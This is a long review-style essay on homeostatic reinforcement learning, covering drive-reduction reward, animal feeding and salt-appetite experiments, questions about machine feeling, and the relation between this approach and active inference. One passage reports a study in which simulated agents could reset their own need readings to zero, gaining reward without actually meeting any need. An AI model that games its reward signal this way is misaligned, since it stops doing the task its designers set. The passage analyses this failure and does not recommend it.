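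To explain the rats that would not run for milk in the stomach, Keramati and Gutkin separate what an outcome does to the body, $K$, from what the animal estimates it will do, written $\hat{K}$ ("K-hat"). The estimate comes from taste, smell and other sensory properties. It determines the reward, while the real effect determines what happens to the body:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + \hat{K}), \qquad H_{t+1} = H_t + K.$$

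For an animal 3 units short of food, with the same exponents as before, the two can come apart:

| Outcome | Real effect $K$ | Estimate $\hat{K}$ | Reward | Deficit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk by mouth | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Milk by stomach tube | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Saccharin | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The estimate also solves a timing problem. Digestion can take hours, but dopamine neurons, which probably carry the reward prediction error, respond to unexpected food immediately.

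Keramati and Gutkin applied homeostatic reinforcement learning to an experiment that McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty pigeons learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water by mouth to one group and directly into the stomach to the other. The group that got water by mouth switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, and then gradually stopped. The other group never switched. In the simulation, pecking rises as the pigeons learn that the yellow key gives water, then falls as their thirst goes away. Ordinary reinforcement learning explains only the rise, and a classical model of homeostasis explains only the fall.

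With the parameters from that experiment, the model also reproduced a second experiment, in which the birds stopped after the same total amount of water regardless of how it was delivered. A simulated agent that received half its water by tube learned to expect only half a unit per peck. It therefore pecked more slowly but continued until it reached the same setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin predict that real animals will become sated sooner when more of the water comes by mouth.

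They also predict a burst of activity after a cut in the dose. In another simulation, the agent presses a lever for 1 gram at a time during the first hour, and then the dose falls to 0.125 grams. The agent hasn't yet learned of the change, so it waits as long as usual before pressing again. It then presses several times in quick succession to make up the shortfall, and settles at a steady rate. A classical homeostatic model predicts a direct shift from a low steady rate to a high one.

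The simulation sets $\hat{K}$ to zero for water that the animal cannot taste, so its explanation of the stomach-tube result is less impressive than it looks. An animal could in principle learn what such water does. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Grove and colleagues in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better. The effects of water after swallowing can therefore apparently shape preferences, at least in mice and under some conditions.

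Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, include a rule by which the estimate can be learned. After each outcome it moves a fraction of the way towards the real effect:

$$\hat{K} \leftarrow \hat{K} + \alpha\,(K - \hat{K}).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, an animal that expects a sweetener to provide one unit of energy will expect less than half a unit after seven sips that provide none. The rule is a sensible account of learning about food, but if it also applied to the yellow key, the estimate for water by tube would climb from zero towards the true amount, and McFarland's pigeons should eventually have pecked for it. The original explanation holds only if animals correct their estimates just for things they can taste, or if the delay is too long for them to make the connection.

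### Salt hunger and overeating

Uchida and colleagues used the theory to model the appetite for sodium, which is rewarding when an animal lacks it and unpleasant otherwise. Their agent started with a sodium level of 0 and a setpoint of 50, and at each step it drank salt water or did nothing. It also lost sodium over time. After about 20 trials it was drinking almost every time. It passed the setpoint after about 80 trials, learned that drinking had become a punishment, and stopped. By about trial 140 its sodium had fallen too low, and it began drinking again.

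Uchida and colleagues call this successful regulation, and the agent does stay near its setpoint, but its control is rather crude. It keeps a single value for drinking, whatever its sodium level, so it has to be punished several times before it stops and rewarded several times before it starts again. An agent that learned a separate value for each sodium level could stop on time.

The same model reproduced the results of a puzzling experiment on mice that lacked sodium. Putting salt water into their stomachs beforehand did not significantly change how much salt water they drank, but a constant salty taste during the test made them drink less. In the simulation, the constant taste leads the agent to expect sodium whatever it does, so it values doing nothing almost as highly as drinking. Uchida and colleagues also gave an agent separate needs for water and sodium and reproduced the results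 of tests in which mice chose between two bottles. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) extends the account from drinking to the dopamine responses that sodium produces.

A theory on which animals seek balance also has to explain why they so often overeat. The editors of the journal eLife put this to Keramati and Gutkin when they first rejected the 2014 paper, mentioning obesity and drug-taking. The revised version includes a simulation of very palatable food, which carries a bonus $T$ that does not depend on need:

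$$r = D(H) - D(H + K) + T.$$

When drive is the squared deviation of one variable, the taste bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by $T/2K$. Suppose a mouthful provides one unit of food ($K = 1$) and the bonus is 2 ($T = 2$). An animal at its setpoint loses 1 by overshooting but gains 2 from the taste, so it eats. At one unit above the setpoint, it would lose 3 and gain 2 from another mouthful, so it stops. In the simulation, agents that started 50 units below the setpoint returned to it on normal food and settled above it on palatable food with the same calories. They also preferred the palatable food when they could choose.

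This reproduces overeating, but only by adding a reward, $T$, that is unrelated to need. Homeostatic reinforcement learning was attractive because the designer would no longer have to decide what is rewarding, and adding $T$ is such a decision. A mistaken $\hat{K}$ explains some of the same behaviour without $T$, since an animal that overestimates what sweet food provides will find it too rewarding. But it cannot explain why the animal keeps eating when full, because a larger estimate would also increase the expected overshoot.

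### Bodies that change without acting

In the original theory, the body changes only when the agent acts. Laurençon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* that an agent that reached its setpoint could therefore stop acting forever. The theory also discounted rewards by the number of actions instead of by elapsed time, so a reward one action away had the same value whether the action took a second or an hour.

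Laurençon and colleagues' version runs in continuous time, with a body that uses up its resources even at rest. Reward is the rate at which drive falls. The proof carries over, and the discounted reward now equals the present drive plus $\ln\gamma$ times the discounted deviation over the rest of the agent's life. Since $\ln\gamma$ is negative when $\gamma$ is below 1, more reward again means less deviation. They describe drive as roughly measuring an animal's discomfort, although nothing in the formula implies that the agent feels any.

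The agent moves around a square that contains four resources. It knows from the start how far each internal variable is from its setpoint, but not how its body works. It trains one neural network to predict how its body and position will change and another to estimate its future deviation from the setpoints. After training, the second network gave lower estimates near whichever resource the agent lacked, so the agent had learned where to go for each need.

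The agent also gets tired. It can't run beyond one level of muscle fatigue, and it can't walk beyond a higher one. This is a mild form of what *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) calls vulnerability, in which a body in poor condition is less able to look after itself.

*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurençon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar agent with two resources, whose setpoints were 1 and 2. While the agent explored, both levels fell below zero. A real store of food cannot be negative, and an animal that ran out so early would not have survived to learn from it. After about 3,000 steps neither level dropped below 1 again, and by 14,000 the agent was walking directly between the two resources, although about 30% of its actions were still random. However, the environment was deterministic, the resources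 never moved or ran out, and one of the available actions was to go to a resource.

More needs make learning harder. With ten levels for each of four needs and a hundred locations, an agent faces a million combinations of body and place, too many to visit one by one. Deep learning helps because a neural network can estimate values for combinations the agent has not encountered. Even so, Laurençon, Bhargava and colleagues warn that their algorithm may fail to converge when there are many internal variables. According to Yoshida and colleagues, Dulberg and colleagues found in 2023 that agents divided into parts, one for each need, did better in complex environments than agents that learned to satisfy all their needs together. Each part learns to satisfy its own need, and the parts then compete over what the agent does next.

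Yoshida's simulated agents receive images and readings from their bodies, and control their movements directly. They learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of having to reach food. In an earlier study by Yoshida and colleagues, an agent that was simply rewarded for capturing food did not learn to regulate itself, which suggests that tying reward to need matters in practice. According to the 2025 review, the approach has also worked on a physical robot.

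Yoshida and colleagues hope to extend the theory beyond bodily needs. They cite a proposal that people treat financial goals as setpoints, and evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates the body, track social contact in a similar way. These extensions would answer the objection that the theory covers too few rewards. But if every goal can count as a setpoint, it is unclear what behaviour the theory would rule out.

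### When an agent can reset its own needs

The proof describes the policy that earns the most reward, which an agent may never find. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents three needs: to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. Each need grew over time, and satisfying it earned a reward equal to the reduction in drive. The agents received a separate reward for finishing a task, such as using a key to get through a door to a goal.

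Each of the three needs started at 0.5, so drive, the sum of their squares, started at 0.75. The cancellation in Keramati and Gutkin's proof applies here too, so no agent could earn more than 0.75 from its needs in one attempt. Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. On each of the 200 layouts checked for each task, at least one way of finishing the task earned more than 0.75, so an ideal agent would use the reset once or twice and still finish.

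Agents trained with a standard deep learning algorithm did not learn this. With the reset available, only 2 of 80 learned the door task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, none of 20 learned with the reset and all 20 learned without it. The agents that failed kept acting almost at random. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, agents learned the door task in every run.

These agents failed at Metoyer's task, but a reset fully meets the criterion of drive reduction because it brings each need to its setpoint. A rat cannot relieve its hunger by changing a reading, because the reading is separate from the shortage of food. In Metoyer's program, the need is only the number used to calculate the reward, so changing the number is the same as meeting the need.

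## Where a feeling could lie in an agent rewarded for reducing need

Homeostatic reinforcement learning began as a theory of what animals do and made no claim about what they feel. In theories of learning, animals seek reward, but reward is often defined as whatever animals seek. To avoid this circularity, Keramati and Gutkin made bodily stability the goal and derived reward from it, since a physiologist can measure stability without knowing what the animal chooses. Their proof holds whether or not relief feels like anything, so an argument that such an agent could feel needs a further premise connecting feeling with homeostasis.

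### Machines with something at stake

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has defended such a premise for decades. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) describe feelings as "a mental expression of the state of life in the body", which helps regulate behaviour. They complain that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals these are. A machine that had to keep itself within viable limits would have a goal of its own, and might acquire "equivalents to feeling" to judge how it was doing. They suggest building it from soft materials. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* gives the example of a robot that detects a cut in its skin and starts a repair.

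Man and Damasio do not think that regulation is enough for feeling. In passages that Science News quotes, they write that today's robots lack feelings because nobody has designed them to represent their internal state in a way that would let them experience it. Damasio similarly says in Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026) that bacteria regulate themselves but do not feel, because they have no nervous system to represent the condition of the body.

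A homeostatic learner has a fairly good claim to be on the right side of this line. Like the robot with the two lamps, it receives readings of its internal variables, but it also judges every outcome by its effect on them. However, the requirement that a representation *permit experience* assumes what we want to find out. Without an independent account of which representations do that, we can't tell whether a list of deficits in a computer's memory does.

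*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) describes a small neural network that classifies images of handwritten digits. The network has something at stake because the digits it "ingests" alter its learning rate, which controls how much it changes after each example. Digits from 0 to 4 lower the rate and digits from 5 to 9 raise it. Every 100 images or so, the network can ingest the current digit or reject it. It decides by simulating two versions of itself, one with the altered rate and one without, and testing both on recent images. Man and colleagues compare this to asking, "How does this object make me feel?"

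Man and colleagues then made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that an image of a nine might suddenly count as a zero. When swaps were most frequent, about one every 100 images, the accuracy of a network with a constant learning rate fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. When the labels stayed fixed, the constant rate worked slightly better. They did not compare their network with standard methods for adjusting learning rates, so the experiment doesn't show that self-regulation is a particularly good way to adjust them.

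The network is also less vulnerable than Man and colleagues suggest. They say that misreading a digit can lead it to mispredict the digit's effects. In their published pseudocode, however, the change in learning rate depends on the label the network *predicts*, so a nine that it mistakes for a zero lowers the rate as a real zero would. They also write that the object of the game is "simply to keep playing the game", but the network cannot die, because the program loops forever however badly it classifies.

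Still, the design suggests where to look for a feeling. The network evaluates an object by predicting how it would affect the network's functioning. A homeostatic learner similarly estimates how much a mouthful will reduce its drive, but it also computes several other quantities that could be good or bad for it.

### One drink, four answers

Suppose that an agent is 3 units short of water and that its drive is the square of the shortage. It is searching for water and has learned that half the time there is a pool round the next corner and otherwise nothing. This time there is a pool. The agent drinks one unit per step, discounts later rewards by 0.9 and loses no water in the meantime. Its learned value for standing at the pool is the discounted sum of the reductions in drive still to come, $5 + 0.9 \times 3 + 0.81 \times 1 = 8.51$.

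| Moment | Drive | Learned value | Reward just received | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 9 | 3.4 | | |
| Sees the pool | 9 | 7.7 | 0 | +3.4 |
| Reaches the pool | 9 | 8.5 | 0 | 0 |
| First mouthful | 4 | 3.9 | 5 | 0 |
| Second mouthful | 1 | 1.0 | 3 | 0 |
| Third mouthful | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent's drive is how bad it feels, it feels equally bad until it drinks and best after the third mouthful, though only in the sense that nothing is wrong. If the feeling is the reward, the agent feels best at the first mouthful. If the feeling is the reward prediction error, the agent is delighted to see the pool but indifferent to drinking, because the water is exactly what it expected. If the feeling is the learned value, a kind of hope, the agent feels best at the edge of the pool and worse with every mouthful, since it has less relief to look forward to. A cue that predicted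 cold or pain could have a negative value, which would be dread.

None of these fully accounts for feeling good or bad. Drive works best for lasting discomfort, which is hard to explain with theories based on rates of change. An agent that stayed 3 units short all afternoon would have a drive of 9 the whole time. But drive leaves out pleasure. Prediction error leaves out the enjoyment of an expected drink, and learned value changes in the wrong direction when the agent drinks.

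Each quantity in the algorithm could correspond to a feeling, with drive as thirst, reward as relief, prediction error as pleasant surprise and value as hope. This fits how people talk, but the algorithm uses reward and prediction error to change what the agent will do in future. Once training is over, an engineer can delete both, and the agent will still walk to the pool and drink. It still needs the readings of its internal variables, because its policy depends on them. So if relief is the reward signal, a trained agent could go on behaving as if drinking relieved it after the relief had been removed. Perhaps feelings are only for learning, but then they do not explain why a thirsty agent drinks now.

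### What pleasure follows in people and animals

The physiologist Michel Cabanac found that the same stimulus can be pleasant or unpleasant depending on the state of the body. Cool water on the hand feels good to someone who is overheated and unpleasant to someone who is chilled. The reward formula predicts this reversal, since a unit of water gives a reward of 5 to the agent that is 3 units short and −1 to an agent at its setpoint. Drive alone does not predict it, because drive describes only the agent's overall condition and not the stimulus. In rodents, the dopamine response to a salty taste also grows with sodium deprivation and shrinks with satiety, and Duriez and colleagues reproduced this pattern with homeostatic agents. The dopamine response is not a measure of pleasure, however.

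People can say how they feel, so we can compare the candidates directly. In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026) had 101 participants choose repeatedly between two images, each of which could win or lose them up to $5. Participants saw the outcomes of both images and regularly rated how pleasant they felt. All the candidates imply that a larger win should feel better, but they differ on how expectations and the rejected image's outcome should affect the rating. If only reward matters, expectations should make no difference. If only prediction error matters, expecting an extra dollar should lower the rating by as much as winning an extra dollar raises it. If people compare their result with that of the image they rejected, a higher payment from that image should lower the rating.

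The ratings fitted a combination of all three. Someone who expected $3, won $4 and saw that the other image paid $5 would have reason to feel good about the money and the surprise but bad about the choice. The homeostatic learners described so far don't compare their outcome with what another choice would have brought. Parr and colleagues also found, in three tasks, that participants preferred options that had made them feel better, beyond what the money explained. If feelings affect choice separately from reward, we can't simply identify them with reward, at least when the reward is money. It is less clear how far this applies to thirst.

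The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has long argued that pleasure and motivation can occur separately. He calls them "liking" and "wanting", using quotation marks to distinguish the technical terms from the everyday words. Researchers usually measure "liking" in animals by facial reactions to tastes. Opioids change these reactions, while manipulating dopamine mostly does not (Dayan, 2022, *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*). "Wanting" is the pull that something exerts on behaviour, and it depends on dopamine. People with an addiction may intensely "want" a drug that they no longer much "like".

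Changing dopamine mostly doesn't change "liking", which counts against treating the reward prediction error as pleasure, since much evidence suggests that dopamine carries that error. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* disagrees with Berridge, arguing that people are normally willing to work for what they rate as pleasant, so liking and wanting are two aspects of one system. In its example of a 50% chance of juice worth 1, the motivational state has a value of 0.5 before the outcome, and the emotional state has a value of 1 when the juice arrives. The prediction error at that point would be only 0.5, so this view also places pleasure in the outcome. Both sides of the dispute therefore give reasons to look for pleasure somewhere other than prediction error.

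Dayan offers an explanation of why an animal would need "liking" as well as "wanting". "Liking" is an early guess at what digestion will later show, much like Keramati and Gutkin's estimate from taste. Dayan represents the guess by a function $\phi$ and adds its change to the ordinary prediction error:

$$\delta = r + [\phi(s') - \phi(s)] + V(s') - V(s).$$

Suppose there is no discounting and a morsel is worth 1 after digestion. If the agent's guess $\phi$ rises from 0 to 1 at the first taste, the agent gets credit immediately. When the nutrients arrive, the real reward $r$ is 1 and $\phi$ drops back to 0, so the agent does not count the food twice. If the morsel is sweet but has no nutrients, the drop cancels the earlier credit. The agent therefore learns faster when taste predicts nutrients well, and a misleading taste does not distort its values in the end.

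This is an elegant account of learning, but if it were also a formula for felt pleasure, the withdrawal of the guess would be as unpleasant as the taste was pleasant. People don't feel a pang an hour after lunch when the sugar reaches the blood. Dayan does not equate "liking" with what people report, so this isn't an objection to the theory, but anyone who uses it as a theory of feeling would have to explain why only the rise in $\phi$ is felt.

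The largest problem for locating feeling in homeostatic reward is that people may not feel the signal that keeps food rewarding. Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025) argue in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* that this signal arises in the gut during digestion and is *subliminal*. They treat taste and smell as secondary signals that come earlier and help with learning. Keramati and Gutkin drew nearly the opposite lesson from stomach-tube experiments, in which reward depended on taste.

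Sung and Small (2025), in *In defense of pleasure*, describe evidence that signals from the gut can make people eat more of a flavour, and can change the brain's response to it, independently of any change in how much they say they like it. Ultra-processed foods also lead people to overeat, although participants in the studies did not rate them as more likeable. Sung and Small conclude that these unfelt signals are necessary and sufficient to sustain food reward. Illness after eating, by contrast, usually comes with unpleasant sensations that people notice.

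If this is right, then for food, the process in our bodies that most resembles drive reduction happens without being felt. The same process in a machine would be no better evidence of felt relief than it is in the human gut. The conscious part seems to be closer to the early estimate of relief, which depends on the body's current state and can be wrong. Keramati and Gutkin's learner computes such an estimate from the taste of a mouthful. The estimate therefore looks like a better candidate for a feeling than the relief itself, though the unfelt signals in the gut also show that a signal can guide learning without being felt.

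### Can needs be added up?

All these candidates except the internal readings depend on a single number. Solms and colleagues argue that needs cannot be combined in this way. If an animal in a burning building were 8 out of 10 overheated and 8 out of 10 suffocated, adding the two would give a "total need" of 16 out of 20. The animal could lower that total by moving away from the flames while ignoring the lack of oxygen, and it would die.

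The example is a weaker objection to homeostatic reinforcement learning than to a crude sum. With the exponents used earlier, deviations of 8 and 8 give a drive of $\sqrt{8^4 + 8^4} \approx 90.5$. Cooling down completely reduces it to 64, and only air will reduce it further. Although the reward combines the two needs, the agent's state keeps temperature and oxygen separate, so it can learn to seek shade when it is too hot and an open window when it is short of oxygen.

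Solms and colleagues give a better version of the objection in a footnote, where they say that a single number hides hard limits on survival. If a deviation of 9 is fatal, moving from deviations of 8 and 8 to 0 and 9.2 kills the agent, but it also lowers the drive from 90.5 to about 84.6, so the agent would receive a reward. A designer can prevent this with a large penalty for death or a drive that becomes infinite at the limit, but the basic formula has neither.

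The same footnote concedes that any agent must eventually use one criterion to choose between plans. The paper uses expected free energy, which it says comes from a model that keeps the needs distinct and ensures that each is met. But keeping needs distinct doesn't ensure that each is met. When preferences for different needs are independent, their logarithms add, so good results on some needs can make up for a bad result on another unless the designer gives fatal readings an extremely low probability in those preferences. Both kinds of agent track several needs but combine them into one score, and both need special treatment for limits that must never be crossed.

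The objection does have some force, though, as an argument about *where* a feeling could be. If thirst were only a drive of 9, it would feel the same as hunger with a drive of 9. The difference has to come from the separate readings, so a felt thirst would need at least the readings, which make it thirst, and some evaluation, which makes it unpleasant. The evaluation could be a fairly coarse summary. Feldman, Bliss-Moreau and Lindquist, in *The neurobiology of interoception and affect*, propose that the interoceptive system compresses signals from the organs as it turns them into affect, which would explain why people can feel bad without knowing what is wrong.

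Another option is to keep the rewards separate, as in Dulberg and colleagues' modular agents, whose separate learners compete for control. If such an agent were 3 units short of both food and water, the first unit of water would give the thirst learner a reward of 5 and the hunger learner nothing, whereas a single learner would receive about 2.9. Yoshida and colleagues note that Dulberg's group connects this design with the idea of multiple selves in theories of consciousness.

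Giving each need its own learner avoids the objection to summing needs into one reward, but it makes it harder to say what would feel the thirst. The thirst learner has the reward and the prediction error, yet it controls the body only when it wins out over the other learners. In the Nautilus interview, Damasio treats unity as essential to consciousness and attributes it to having one body that sends signals about itself to one brain. A modular agent has one body but several learners, so it would meet that condition only in part. With a single learner, there is only one possible subject of the feeling, but the reward mixes the needs together.

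### What engineers claim for interoceptive AI

Engineers who call their systems interoceptive mostly avoid these questions. In *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023) want agents that choose goals according to their needs and cope with a changing world. They give an agent's internal states three features. The states have their own dynamics and are connected to the environment only through a boundary, as body temperature is connected to the weather through the skin. They stay relatively stable because the agent regulates them. They are also the primary source of reward.

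This definition does not require a body. Lee and colleagues prefer a functional notion of "internal" to an anatomical one, and suggest applications in transport, manufacturing and financial modelling. They also say the framework could serve as a computational account of affect. That claim is about modelling affect, so it can be true even if no agent built on the framework has any.

*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) states more explicitly that its references to consciousness science do not imply that artificial agents have or will have subjective experience. The framework sets four measurable requirements. An interoceptive agent must estimate its own operating condition, such as its energy or internal load, and keep that condition within bounds when something disturbs it. It must also track its uncertainty and let this change how it learns, explores or decides. When its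 internal condition deteriorates, it must adjust its subgoals without relying only on an external reward. A battery gauge that only reports to the user would not count, because its reading does not affect what the machine does.

Candia-Rivera's proposed reward subtracts an internal cost from the reward for the task:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, c_H,$$

where $c_H$ grows as internal variables leave their preferred ranges and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. Candia-Rivera suggests that success at the task may then be unable to compensate for severe internal instability, as survival overrides opportunity in animals. With any fixed $\lambda$ and a finite cost, however, a sufficiently valuable task can compensate. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the task pays 11, the agent comes out ahead by accepting an internal cost of 10.

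## Whether the two models compute the same thing

The internal cost in Candia-Rivera's formula could also express probability, with higher costs for bodily conditions that a healthy agent is in less often. If all such costs can be expressed this way, homeostatic reinforcement learning and active inference may be the same model in two notations. A theory that attributed feeling to only one of them would then be relying on a difference in notation.

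### Drive as surprise

Keramati and Gutkin proposed a translation in their 2014 paper. They suppose that evolution has confined each species to a limited range of bodily states, and that the probability of finding an animal in state $H$ falls exponentially as its drive rises:

$$p(H) = \frac{e^{-D(H)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The surprise of being in that state is then

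$$-\ln p(H) = D(H) + \ln Z.$$

Drive and surprise differ only by a constant, which cancels when an outcome $K$ moves the body from $H$ to $H + K$:

$$r = D(H) - D(H+K) = \ln \frac{p(H+K)}{p(H)}.$$

The reward is therefore the fall in surprise. Take an animal that is 3 units short of food, with a drive equal to the square of the shortage. One unit of food lowers the drive from 9 to 4, which gives a reward of 5, so the new state is $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as the old one. A squared drive corresponds to a normal distribution with a precision of 2. The setpoint is its mean, and a steeper drive corresponds to a higher precision.

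Some work on active inference uses terms similar to those of homeostatic reinforcement learning. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* identifies an agent's preferences with a steady-state distribution, to which the agent returns after a disturbance. *Needing* describes a need as "pervasive surprise", a measure of the distance from the preferred state.

The weak point is the claim that $p(H)$ describes how often animals are actually found in each bodily state. If the members of a species are hungry most of the time, their most common energy level is below the level at which they do best, so a distribution fitted to the species would put the setpoint too low. According to Yoshida and colleagues, *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control* (Hulme, Morville and Gutkin, 2019) connects drive to the probability of surviving. That avoids the problem, but drive then measures danger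 rather than rarity. The exponential form is also an assumption, chosen because it turns surprise into drive.

The translation carries over Keramati and Gutkin's assumptions about how needs combine. With their exponents, a unit of food gives a reward of 5 to an agent that is 3 units short of food, but only about 2.9 if the agent is also 3 units short of water. The corresponding preference distribution therefore has to make food and water statistically dependent. An active inference agent with an independent preference for each need would value the food at 5 however thirsty it was, but its designer could remove this difference by giving it a joint preference over food and water.

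### Agreement over a single step

Suppose that an agent senses its body perfectly and knows that action $a$ will change it by $K_a$. It then predicts a single reading with certainty. There is no ambiguity, and its expected free energy is just the surprise of that reading:

$$G(a) = D(H + K_a) + \ln Z = \big[D(H) + \ln Z\big] - r(a).$$

The bracket is the same for every action, so actions with lower expected free energy have higher reward, and both agents rank actions identically. Their choice probabilities also match if the reward learner follows the common rule of picking each action with probability proportional to $e^{\gamma r(a)}$.

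*Active inference* (2019) calls the contrast between seeking reward and matching preferences "a false distinction" in one sense, because one can interpret a reward function as the logarithm of a preference. It notes that log preferences are defined only up to an additive constant, which is why $\ln Z$ does not affect the ranking.

Multiplying by a constant does matter when the results of actions are uncertain. In the earlier choice, one unit of food for certain leaves a drive of 4, and a coin toss between nothing and two units leaves an average drive of 5, so a reward learner takes the certain unit. The active inference agent subtracts the entropy of the outcome from the average drive. The entropy of a coin toss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so the toss scores 4.31 and the agent also takes the certain unit, which scores 4.

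Halving every drive also halves the reward learner's rewards, so its choice stays the same. The active inference agent now scores the certain unit at 2 and the toss at $2.5 - 0.69 = 1.81$, so it gambles. Because entropy has a natural unit and drive does not, a designer who adds them must decide how much drive one unit of entropy is worth.

The two models agree again when preferences are sharp enough. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, prove that active inference maximises reward when the preferred distribution puts all its probability on the reward-maximising outcomes. In the coin-toss example, multiplying the original drive by anything above 0.69 is enough to make them agree. The sign of the entropy term also varies between formulations. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) describes one in which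 active inference favours actions that make outcomes less variable.

### Why several steps are different

Da Costa and colleagues also show that standard active inference can match the best reward-seeking behaviour when it plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further. This is because the standard agent scores fixed sequences of actions, whereas the best policy can make later actions depend on what happens after earlier ones.

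For example, suppose a hungry animal can enter a river that will carry it to the left or right bank with equal probability. There is a 3-unit meal uphill from the left bank and another downhill from the right. If the animal stays where it is, it will get 2 units of food in the same amount of time. The plans "enter, then go uphill" and "enter, then go downhill" each find a meal only half the time, for an average of 1.5 units, so an agent that compares fixed plans stays where it is. But an animal that entered the river would see which bank it had reached and could always find the 3-unit meal. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) develops a recursive version of active inference that accounts for such later choices and can match the best policy over any finite number of steps.

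The two models also differ in whether they need discounting. A homeostatic learner must discount future rewards to avoid dangerous detours, whereas active inference adds up the surprise expected at each step, which penalises time spent in a bad state even without discounting.

Keramati and Gutkin make a prediction that might seem to test whether the two models compute the same thing. If one outcome moves an animal toward its setpoint and another moves it away by the same amount, they expect the animal to choose the helpful outcome first. For example, they would expect an animal 3 units short of its setpoint to gain 2 units and then lose them, rather than lose 2 and then regain them.

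| Order | Deficits | Reward, no discounting | Reward, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Summed drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain first | 3, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Loss first | 3, 5, 3 | 0 | −1.6 | 34 |

A reward learner chooses the gain first only if it discounts future rewards. An active inference agent chooses the gain first whether or not it discounts, because the summed drive is lower that way. An animal that took the gain first would therefore support the prediction without showing which model was correct.

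### What it is worth to find out

So far the agent has known its own condition. Now suppose that it is 3 units short of either food or water, with equal probability, and has enough of the other. It can look, which shows whether it lacks food or water, or wait, which gives a blank reading. Neither action changes its body. On the next step, it can take one unit of food or one unit of water. The drive is 9 in either bodily state, and the agent has no preference among the three possible readings.

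| | Look | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Expected drive after this step | 9 | 9 |
| Information gain | 0.69 | 0 |
| Expected free energy, without the constant | 8.31 | 9 |
| Reward on this step | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted reward on the next step | 4.5 | 2.2 |

Under active inference, looking scores better than the other action by $\ln 2$, so with $\gamma = 1$ the agent looks with probability two thirds. If the reading were right only 90% of the time, the advantage would shrink to about 0.37. A reward learner that considers only the present step is indifferent, because neither action reduces its drive.

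A reward learner that plans over its beliefs does prefer to look. Looking tells it what it lacks, so it can always earn 5 on the next step, or 4.5 after discounting. If it waits, it has to guess. A correct guess earns 5 and a wrong one earns about −0.06, because an unneeded unit takes the agent slightly past a setpoint. The average is 2.2 after discounting. The information is therefore worth about 2.3 to the agent, even though its reward formula has no term for information.

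The agent may not have to plan. If its state includes the latest reading, an ordinary learner will discover by trial and error that looking leads to higher-value states, just as an animal learns the value of a light that comes before food.

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, explains how the two calculations are related. A planner that assumes it will learn nothing from future observations sees no point in looking, because it expects to have to guess anyway. Expected free energy is that planner's objective plus a bonus for information. Wei proves a bound on how far an agent using expected free energy can fall short of the best reward-seeking policy. In the example, the bonus of 0.69 stands in for the 2.3 that a planner would calculate if it accounted for what it could learn from future observations.

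The bonus is only an approximation because it does not depend on whether the information is useful. Suppose a single fruit supplied both food and water. Knowing which one the agent lacked would then be useless, and a reward learner planning over beliefs would assign no value to looking. The active inference agent would still assign it a value of 0.69, and would accept a slightly higher drive in order to look. Wei warns that information gain can distract an agent from its task in this way. An experiment that offered animals useless information about their own bodies, with a small penalty for looking, would distinguish these two agents better than one that offered useful information.

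Even that experiment would not fully separate the frameworks, because designers can add the bonus to a homeostatic learner or remove it from an active inference agent. Yoshida and colleagues regard intrinsic motivation, which includes rewards for exploring unfamiliar states, as a complement to homeostatic reward. The Cape Town forager of August 2026 ran without the bonus, which made it, in Wei's terms, a reward maximiser with an uncertain model of its body.

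### Rewarding an agent for not knowing

The agents in Keramati and Gutkin's original model have exact readings of their deficits. Keramati and Gutkin suggest a version with noisy readings as future work, and think it might help explain distorted self-perception in disorders such as anorexia nervosa. That version needs a rule for computing drive from an uncertain belief about the deficit, and an obvious rule gives badly wrong results.

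Suppose an agent is 3 units short of either food or water but doesn't know which. On average, it estimates that it is 1.5 units short of each, and putting those averages into the drive formula gives a drive of about 3.2. When it looks and finds out which one it lacks, its drive rises to 9. The agent receives a punishment of 5.8 for looking, so it will learn not to look.

The remedy is to compute the drive for each possible state and then average the results, which gives 9 both before and after the agent looks. An active inference agent avoids the mistake because its score is already an average over possible outcomes. This is a practical advantage, though a careful designer can build a reward learner that does the same.

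### Habits, plans and dopamine

An animal that has learned to press a lever for food usually stops pressing if the experimenter makes the food unappealing, for instance by feeding the animal until it is full. After long training, however, rats often keep pressing. The usual explanation is that a habit has taken over and its stored value is out of date.

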